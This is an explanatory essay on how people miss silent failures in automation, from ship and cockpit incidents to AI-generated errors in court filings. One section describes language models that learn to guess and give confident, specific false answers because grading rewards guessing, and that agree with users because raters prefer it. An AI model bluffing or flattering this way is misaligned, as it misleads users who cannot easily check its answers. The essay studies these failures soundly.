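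The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never found the next buoy, but when asked, he told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track." The captain had been asking about buoys to check the instruments, but this answer was itself based on the GPS. Lookouts then reported a yellow light, red lights that probably belonged to radio towers on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did not act on it.

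At about 10:20 p.m. the ship swerved unexpectedly. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond. He had the two receivers compared only after the grounding. The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, though the times it gives for the loose cable and the grounding are about 33 and a half hours apart.

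The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed the company's training and the design of the bridge system. The officers had more opportunity to find the error than the Turkish Airlines crew did, mainly because they had a full day of calm sailing in which to check a second instrument. But the equipment makers had also let one device pass an invalid position to another without a warning that anyone was likely to notice.

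### False satellite signals

The Royal Majesty's receiver did detect that it had lost the satellites. Modern ships and aircraft also face spoofing, in which someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals. The receiver calculates a position from them and may mark it as valid. Jamming, which drowns out the real signals, is easier to detect because it usually leaves the receiver without a position.

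How easily a crew notices a false position depends partly on how that position changes. If an aircraft's position jumps to another country, the map display no longer matches the planned route. A position that drifts gradually, as the ship's did, looks much more like normal flight.

Pilots can check a satellite position against ground radio beacons or against an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movement with onboard motion sensors. The comparison works only while the sources are independent. If the aircraft has used a false satellite position to correct the inertial one, the two may agree and both be wrong, as happened with the two dead-reckoning positions on the Royal Majesty.

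### Noticing the aircraft before the display

Automatic flight systems work in modes, and each mode determines what the system controls and what its target is. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the automation will do next. When RETARD appeared on their displays, the Turkish Airlines crew lacked this awareness and continued as if the autothrottle would hold their selected speed.

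An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how a surprise develops. The crew misunderstands what the system is set to do, perhaps because a pilot made a wrong entry or the system changed modes by itself. They do not notice the mismatch, and the aircraft later does something they did not expect.

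The surprise therefore comes when the crew detects the problem, which may be long after it began. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered the problem because the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, rather than from displays of the automation's status. Detecting the problem this late can leave too little time to recover.

"Automation Surprises" (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) found that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The approach of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 met all three conditions. The autothrottle changed mode by itself, the manuals did not explain its link to the left radio altimeter, and the only direct notice of the change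 was a single word on a busy display.

In most automation surprises, the equipment is working as designed, so this research is more about misunderstanding than breakdown. It is still relevant to silent failures, because in both cases the pilot must notice that the system is not doing what they believe it is doing.

### How often pilots are surprised

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They asked 887 pilots for detailed accounts of surprises with the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and can fly it automatically. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

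One crew reported being surprised by the automation after they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and by the time they had worked out why, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The crew then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

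This crew noticed that the plane had stayed level because they knew where the descent should begin. Otherwise, level flight would have looked normal. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the automation stopped holding the chosen rate of climb or descent because the airspeed had strayed too far from its target, and the vertical speed could then change dramatically. The pilots' comments suggested that the displays made these changes hard to follow.

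Experience appeared to help. Of the pilots who had flown another computerized cockpit, 42 percent said they were still surprised, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. But the experienced group had only 19 pilots, and pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. Pilots could also report only the surprises they noticed, a limit that a larger sample would not remove. Someone who misses a mode change with no visible consequences has nothing to report, as with most of the false altimeter heights on the Turkish aircraft.

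Sarter and Woods also watched pilots learning to fly a computerized airliner in a simulator. Across the two studies, pilots became proficient at standard tasks, but even those with considerable experience had trouble following what the system was doing in certain situations. Sarter and Woods attributed part of this difficulty to the design of the displays.

Researchers can measure what pilots miss only if they know when a change occurred and whether the pilot looked at it. Randy Mumaw, a human factors specialist at Boeing, described such an experiment in a talk (Mumaw, 2000, in *What's it doing now?*). He worked with NASA and a University of Illinois team that included Sarter and Christopher Wickens. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while the researchers recorded where the pilots looked.

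At three points in the flight, the researchers artificially changed a mode label on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. A pilot watching only the aircraft's movement would have had little evidence of the change. The researchers could also use the eye recordings to distinguish pilots who never looked at the label from those who looked at it but missed its meaning. Mumaw noted that nobody had yet documented how pilots scan these displays, and that airlines gave them no clear guidance on how to monitor the automation. He thought that pilots need to understand how the system behaves to monitor it well, because they then know where and when to look.

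### Recognizing odd behavior without understanding it

Pilots may quickly notice that an aircraft is doing something strange but still be unable to say why. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested this in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* with 202 airline pilots, 178 of whom returned usable questionnaires. Each pilot read three of five short descriptions in which properly working automation did something unexpected, and gave as many explanations as they could. The researchers had already told them that something unexpected had happened, so the test measured only their ability to explain it.

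| Unexpected behavior | What explains it | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the radio beam that marks the runway's centerline | It approached too fast or at too sharp an angle | 83% |
| It ignores a new altitude and keeps climbing | It had already begun to capture the previous altitude | 49% |
| It ignores a turn command just after takeoff | The system blocks turns until the aircraft reaches a set height | 48% |
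| It does not join the approach to a newly selected runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| It misses an altitude limit during the descent | The computer's calculation, hidden from the pilot, could not meet it | 21% |

Pilots did best on the overshoot, which could happen just as easily to someone flying by hand. They did worst when the cause was in stored data or in calculations that the cockpit does not show. Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted the scores. This seems to conflict with the earlier survey, in which experienced pilots said they were surprised less often. But that survey recorded what pilots thought of their own understanding, while Mauro and colleagues tested it. Pilots may learn from experience what the automation usually does without learning why.

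That kind of knowledge is often enough to detect a fault. A pilot who knows that the speed should stay at 144 knots can see that 126 is wrong without knowing anything about altimeters. But the expectation has to be specific enough for the fault to contradict it, and it has to be right. On the Turkish Airlines approach, the pilots correctly expected idle thrust, which masked the fault for a minute. On the Royal Majesty, the officers based their expectations on the faulty receiver and then found a buoy that seemed to confirm them.

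### Asking for something the user does not know

A person who asks an AI system for an unfamiliar fact knows little that a wrong answer would contradict. For example, a user might ask what year two countries signed a treaty, knowing only that it was after the Second World War. The user would notice that 1912 was wrong, but 1958 and 1963 would seem equally plausible. Any wrong answer within the range the user expects is a silent failure.

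A person might easily catch a mistake in an AI summary of a report they wrote, or in a total they could roughly add up in their head. So the chance of detection depends on the user as well as the output, and it is lowest where the user most needs the answer. An airline pilot is in a better position to notice a failure, because the automation usually performs a task the pilot could do by hand, with a target speed or altitude the pilot selected.

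A user's expectations can also come from the system, as the ship's officers' did, so a second answer that fits a wrong first one may seem to confirm it. A colleague's agreement adds no evidence if the colleague looked at the same answer, just as the captain learned nothing from a reported buoy sighting that was really a GPS reading.

An unnoticed failure in aircraft or ship automation keeps producing evidence, whether or not anyone looks for it. An aircraft with too little thrust keeps slowing down, and a ship on the wrong course eventually passes unexpected lights or runs aground. A wrong date in an AI-generated document, by contrast, has no further effect by itself. The error may come to light when someone acts on it, for instance by citing the date to a person who knows better, or it may never do so.

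However, AI users often have more time to notice an error than pilots do. The Turkish Airlines crew had 24 seconds to notice their falling speed while preparing to land, whereas a reader who doubts a date in an AI answer can usually look it up before relying on it. Time alone is a weak safeguard, though, since the Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day to compare two receivers and still missed the error. Checking was also easier for them, because the second receiver was already on, while the reader of an AI answer has to think of a source and find it.

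## Why people miss errors in systems that are usually right

A user with a second source still has to decide repeatedly when to consult it. When the system is reliable, accepting the output is nearly always the right choice. Psychologists analyze such choices with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how suspicious the person has to be before objecting.

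### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer reads AI outputs one at a time and accepts or objects to each one. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, and accepting a wrong output is a miss. Objecting to a correct output is a false alarm. Accepting a correct output is the fourth possibility, and it is by far the most common when the system is reliable.

Wrong outputs tend to make a reviewer more suspicious than correct ones do, but the two groups overlap, because a false statement can sound more plausible than a true one. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are in the suspicion they arouse. The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects.

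Both quantities follow from two rates. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to, and F the share of correct ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell-shaped curve, in standard deviations. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means a stricter threshold. Lowering the threshold gives a reviewer more hits but also more false alarms, while greater sensitivity (a higher d′) gives more hits for the same number of false alarms. If a failure is completely silent, d′ is zero, so the reviewer objects to wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, and no threshold does better than picking outputs at random.

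### A reviewer and 1,000 outputs

Suppose 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly objects to 5% of the correct outputs. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any particular AI system. The reviewer catches 8 of the 20 errors, misses 12, and raises false alarms on 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Only 8 of the 57 objections, or 14%, are right.

Now suppose the system improves until only 0.2% of its outputs are wrong, and the reviewer works exactly as before. Under 2% of the reviewer's objections are now right, because 1,000 outputs contain only two errors, and the reviewer still objects to about as many correct outputs as before.

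| Average per 1,000 outputs | 2% wrong | 2% wrong, stricter threshold | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Errors missed | 12 | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| False alarms | 49 | 9.8 | 49.9 |
| Objections that are right | 14% | 26% | 1.6% |

A reviewer whose objections nearly always turn out to be wrong has good reason to object less often, because each objection takes up someone's time and colleagues may stop taking the reviewer seriously. The middle column shows the same reviewer, with the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.4), objecting to only 1% of correct outputs. The reviewer makes far fewer wrong objections, and a larger share of all the objections are right. But the reviewer now misses 16 or 17 errors instead of 12, and nobody notices the missed errors until they cause trouble.

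Scoring reviewers by how often their verdicts are right would make this worse. At the 2% error rate, the original reviewer gives the right verdict on 939 of 1,000 outputs, while someone who accepts everything without reading it is right on 980.

Reviewers can be right to require stronger evidence before objecting when errors are rarer. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the odds that a given output is correct are 49 to 1 before review. If 0.2% are wrong, the odds are 499 to 1, so a reviewer needs evidence about ten times as strong to be equally confident in an objection. The right threshold also depends on how harmful a missed error would be compared with a mistaken objection. If a missed error could injure a patient, the reviewer should object readily, even though nearly every objection will be wrong.

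### What people do when targets are rare

The example assumes that the reviewer's rates stay fixed as errors become rarer, but in experiments people's rates change. Most of the evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which participants say whether an image contains a target, such as a T among Ls or a forbidden item in a simulated baggage scan. Making targets rarer can by itself raise the share of them that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%.

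*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance when the target appeared in about half the trials with performance when it was rare, usually in 2 to 5% of trials. When targets were rare, participants more often answered that none was there. Their threshold for reporting a target was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The change in their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other items, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

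Feedback after each answer made the shift larger. Participants mostly heard that they had been right to report nothing, which probably strengthened their expectation that targets were scarce. In some experiments on sorting images into categories without feedback, the shift reversed, and participants widened their idea of what belonged in a category as it became rarer. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where feedback is slow or absent. Many reviewers of AI outputs probably work in such conditions.

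The pooled estimate has other weaknesses. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals favored striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had enough usable data. Few experiments tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, so there is little direct evidence for the 0.2% case in the table.

A stricter threshold may not be the whole explanation either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. Someone who answers "nothing there" without really looking will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which can resemble a stricter threshold. But these lapses should also lower measured sensitivity, and the pooled studies found no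 reliable drop. The two explanations call for different remedies, because resolving to object more readily won't help a person whose mind has wandered find more errors.

Experience offers little protection, as the pooled studies found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists miss up to 30% of targets and baggage screeners up to 95%. Those figures come from real work, so they don't show how many of the misses are due to rarity. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when those hazards are rare.

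Wolfe and colleagues, who introduced the effect to vision researchers, tried seven ways to reduce it, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. It also produced more false alarms, as we would expect if the bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

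People in these experiments know what the target looks like. Someone checking an AI summary may be looking for errors as different as a wrong date, an invented source or a missing qualification, so the effect may not be the same size.

### Watching automation while doing something else

A reviewer's threshold matters only for outputs the reviewer looks at. Complacency, meaning reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right, can lead the reviewer to skip some outputs.

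*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a test of this with 40 people on a computer flight simulation. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

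After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability, so the signs were clear enough to anyone who looked. Participants missed them when they had other work to do and saw no change in the automation's performance that would make them reconsider how closely to watch it.

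The Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam were similarly occupied, finishing a checklist while the autothrottle was supposed to hold their speed. People often give work to an AI system so that they can do something else, and the other task competes for their attention in the same way.

### Acting on a false fire warning

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows an automated report or recommendation that is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make a similar distinction between missing advice, which reveals complacency, and incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias.

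In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots opportunities for both kinds of error in simulated flights. In the best-known test, the pilots received a false report of an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the setting as a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to the false report.

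A low threshold for acting on a fire warning is reasonable, since ignoring a real fire could be disastrous and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. But the other indicators were in the cockpit, and reading them would have been a small burden compared with losing an engine.

Pilots' later accounts suggest that lack of time was not the only problem. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who believes that several indicators agreed will not see the decision as reliance on a single message. Aviation Today gives self-doubt as another possible explanation. Pilots who have not been following events closely may assume that they have fallen behind rather than that the computer is wrong.

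Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve it. Those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this was only a correlation, and more careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

### Alarms that pilots did not hear

With a louder signal, the operator no longer has to decide to look, but may still miss it. Dehais and colleagues tested this in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* with 28 general aviation pilots, who each made two landings in a simulator. An alarm, which Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014) describes as a warning of a landing gear problem, sounded during both landings. During one landing, the pilots also had to deal with windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind.

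Every pilot noticed the alarm in calm conditions. In the windshear, 11 of the 28 (39%) did not report it or react appropriately. Eight of those 11 had not yet flown the calm landing, so they were encountering the alarm for the first time. Prior experience of an alarm therefore seems to help people notice it under pressure.

A person absorbed in one task may fail to notice a sound they could easily hear. Researchers call this inattentional deafness. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* lists two other possible explanations for an unanswered alarm. Pilots may distrust an alarm that has often been false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, or they may find the noise so stressful that they try to silence it before working out what it means. The cry-wolf effect arises because, as with the reviewer's objections, even a fairly accurate alarm is usually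 false when real problems are rare.

*Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) reports that pilots missed alarms in real flight, and distrust is an unlikely explanation. Thirteen pilots and student pilots flew a four-seat aircraft for about an hour while sensors recorded their brain activity. They heard about 900 chirps of two kinds and had to press a button whenever they heard the alarm, which made up 20% of the chirps. An instructor kept them busy with simulated engine failures, low circuits and a search for a grass airstrip that was hard to see from the air.

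The pilots responded to 62% of the alarms on average, with individual rates from 35 to 84%. They pressed the button for only 1.2% of the other chirps, so they could tell the two sounds apart. Both sounds were clearly audible even at full throttle. The pilots missed more alarms when they maneuvered harder. The brain's response to missed alarms was less regular from about 120 milliseconds after the sound. This suggests the disruption began in early processing, before a pilot could have weighed the alarm and chosen to ignore it.

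The average probably understates how well pilots hear alarms, because Callan and colleagues left out five other participants for reasons that included missing too few alarms to analyze. Workload also differs between jobs. In *Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, participants reported all but 4.6% of alarms.

Inattentional deafness could also have affected the 737 MAX crews, who noticed the stick shaker but may not have taken in every later alert.

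### When checking less is reasonable

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They argue that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

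Paying less attention to a system that is rarely wrong can be reasonable, because checking takes time and finds few errors. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example spends one minute on each output. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer spends 125 minutes for every error caught. At 0.2%, it takes 1,250 minutes, or almost 21 hours. If an uncaught error takes five hours to repair later, reading every output saves time at the 2% rate but wastes it at 0.2%, even before counting the time lost to false alarms.

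Alberdi et al. (2009) make the related argument that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation for errors that come from complex decisions under uncertainty, which depend on the particular case, the operator's skill and the design of the computer aid.

Anyone who checks a system at sensible intervals will miss some failures that happen between checks, so a missed failure does not prove that someone was complacent. To tell complacency from sensible checking, researchers need to record how often people look, for example with eye tracking, and compare this with how often they should look, given the system's reliability and the consequences of a miss. Researchers can also make misses more serious or checking easier. People who check sensibly should then check more often, while complacent people may not change how often they check.

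The existing experiments only partly meet this standard. The effects in experts fit both explanations, because an expert may have learned that the system needs fewer checks. The result with changing reliability also fits rational sampling, since a system whose performance varies needs closer watching. However, Parasuraman and colleagues report poor detection for the constant-reliability conditions taken together, including routines whose reliability was constantly low. A rational monitor should watch such a routine closely once its failures become apparent.

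Pilots' response to the false fire warning is harder to defend as rational sampling. A pilot may reasonably spend little time looking at engine instruments when nothing seems wrong. But once a message calls for shutting down an engine, a glance at the other indicators could prevent a serious mistake. Remembering cues that were never there also saves no time.

Even a person who samples rationally needs a good estimate of how often the system fails, and silent failures make that estimate too low. At the 2% error rate, the reviewer catches 8 errors in 1,000 outputs and may conclude that only 0.8% are wrong. If the reviewer then reads only half of the outputs, they will catch about 4 errors per 1,000 outputs produced, and the system may seem to have improved further. The Royal Majesty's officers had the same problem, because they could not use the obvious GPS failures they remembered to estimate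 how often the receiver might fail silently.

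## Wrong answers in fluent text

A reader who has only the text of an AI answer can become suspicious only if something in it looks wrong. Often nothing does, because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates (July 3, June 15 and January 1), all in the requested format.

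Researchers call a plausible false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that such statements are an ordinary result of how developers train and grade the models, although the word suggests a malfunction.

### Where plausible errors come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developers refine it, often partly to reduce false statements.

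Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in the training text. Nothing else about a person helps to predict their birthday, but a model can still learn that a sentence about someone's birthday contains a date. It can therefore complete the sentence fluently whether or not the training text included the right date.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors, picked evenly from all the plausible false statements. The model serves as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that

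error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to all the accepted statements together and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after pretraining.

Both kinds of mistake the judge can make correspond to the model writing false statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model has given too little probability to something people write. The missing probability has to go to other statements, and most of those are false when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the test.

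Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A model that never saw the date can do no better than chance at telling right dates from wrong ones. Its error rate on that task is about one half, which puts the lower bound on its written errors close to 100%. Some birthdays do appear in the training text, and the share of facts that appear there exactly once is a standard estimate of the share that do not appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

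A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be useless for predicting text. Developers can also reduce the errors after pretraining, so the bound does not give the error rate of a finished product. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. Their proof gives little information about how often users will encounter errors.

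### Why models guess

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, one outputs "I don't know," while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The model that guesses scores 76 to the other's 70, despite giving 24 false answers. Developers who train for the higher score will therefore get a model that guesses.

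Kalai and colleagues compare fluent wrong answers to a student's bluffs in an exam. They note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". This makes the error harder to notice, because people usually give a precise answer only when they know it.

Human ratings can have the same effect. In one common form of post-training, people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than "I don't know." *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings may produce errors that match what the user already believes, and users are least likely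 to question those errors.

### Errors inside the text and outside it

Readers can notice some wrong answers without consulting an outside source. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Anyone can count the letters in the question and see that there is one. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York court filing with odd formatting, jumbled sentences and a leftover line that began "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge could suspect an AI tool from the text alone.

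Other errors cannot be found by reading the text, however carefully someone reads it.

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover wording or broken formatting | A chatbot's remark about its own revision | Reading the text |
| Contradiction or impossible date | A person who dies before an event they attend | Reading the text closely |
| Conflict with the question | Two Ds in DEEPSEEK | Comparing the answer with the question |
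| Invented source | A book that nobody wrote | A catalog search, or knowing the supposed author's work |
| Real source, false description | An article cited for a point it does not make | Opening the source |
| Wrong figure | A plausible date or total | Finding where the figure came from |
| Omission | A summary that leaves out an important exception | Reading the whole source, or knowing what should be there |

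Omissions are the hardest of these errors to find. A suspicious reader can search for the title of an invented book, but a missing exception leaves nothing to look up. Editing can also make errors harder to notice, because deleting a leftover chatbot line and repairing the grammar removes signs that might have led a later reader to check the citations.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 AI errors in court cases. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Searching for the case name would expose the made-up citations, but catching most of the other errors would require reading the opinion. The true share of these subtler errors may well be higher, because LawDistrict could count only errors that someone had found.

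### How well readers tell right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge a language model's answers from the text alone. Each of 301 native English speakers in the United States read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers told those who judged trivia answers not to look anything up.

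The researchers also recorded the model's own confidence, which users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave its chosen answer compared with the alternatives. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

The two can be compared by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and checking whether the right one got the higher rating. Someone rating by coin toss would succeed half the time.

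| Model and type of question | Participants reading the usual explanation | The model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 59% | 78% |

If the participants' ratings followed bell-shaped curves, their sensitivity in signal detection terms was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The imagined reviewer, who caught 40% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, had a sensitivity of 1.4. At that false-alarm rate, a reader with the participants' sensitivity would catch only about one error in ten.

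The right-hand column shows that the model's probabilities carried some information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations mostly did not include it. Similarly, the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty marked its data as invalid in a code that the autopilot did not read. The receiver's code was correct, however, while the model's probabilities favored the wrong answer in about a quarter of the pairs.

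A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 54% of pairs correctly with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

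The participants' mistake was mainly in how sure they were. They paid attention to the explanations, lowering their ratings when one expressed uncertainty, and it was reasonable to follow the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases.

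These models got 37 to 50% of the questions wrong, but those rates don't represent ordinary use, because the models are now old and the researchers picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence. A more accurate model would deserve more trust, but its remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to spot.

### Physicians with wrong advice

Physicians who read a suggested diagnosis have knowledge that most of these participants lacked. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course assessed six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted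 clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions.

The group with the flawed suggestions scored lower, averaging 73.3% against 84.9%, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology. Patel also says that only three of the six cases contained errors. The averages differ by 11.6 points, but Patel puts the reduction at 14 points, which may be a statistically adjusted figure. Physicians in the group with the flawed suggestions also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by 18.3 points.

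Because the advice had no errors in half the cases, the effect on the other half was probably about twice the average. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the others by about 23 points, to about 62%. The physicians could reject any suggestion, and some either rejected the bad ones or never looked at them.

The trial compared physicians given flawed advice with physicians given correct advice, and had no group working without AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from correct advice helping the physicians who received it, and we can't tell whether those with flawed advice would have done better alone. The cases were also written descriptions with no patient to examine. In practice, an examination or a test result might have contradicted the flawed advice.

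### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca*, US District Judge P. Kevin Castel traced an AI error from the first draft to its discovery. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. When Avianca argued that he had sued too late, his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply. The reply, filed on March 1, 2023, cited court decisions that did not exist.

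Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca both had a chance to catch the error. LoDuca signed the document because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, so he read the document for flow and grammar and did not look at any of the cases. A check for style cannot catch this sort of error, because a language model writes fluently even when the content is wrong.

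Schwartz looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. The judge could not establish whether he did this before the March filing or before a later one. Schwartz told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and that it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up. He noticed that the case was missing but explained it wrongly, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty explained away the lights they did not expect.

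Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks. On March 15 they told the court that they could not locate most of the cited cases, and listed seven of them. The judge could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. On April 25 the two lawyers submitted what they presented as excerpts. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions that deal with such errors, ChatGPT had generated those as well. The lawyers had gone back to ChatGPT, and its second answer was consistent with its first. They did not begin to admit what had happened until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers had reported the problem.

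By then, a careful reader could have noticed problems in the text. The *Varghese* excerpt starts with a claim over a man's death, then describes a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking. It changes the type of bankruptcy he filed for without explanation and stops before reaching a conclusion. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish". LoDuca had submitted it under his own name, and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

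The outside checks were much more decisive. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic, and the volume and page in the citation belong to another case. Some citations inside the invented opinion were harder to dismiss because they gave the correct names and numbers of real decisions, but those decisions do not contain the quoted words. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

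### What the count of court cases leaves out

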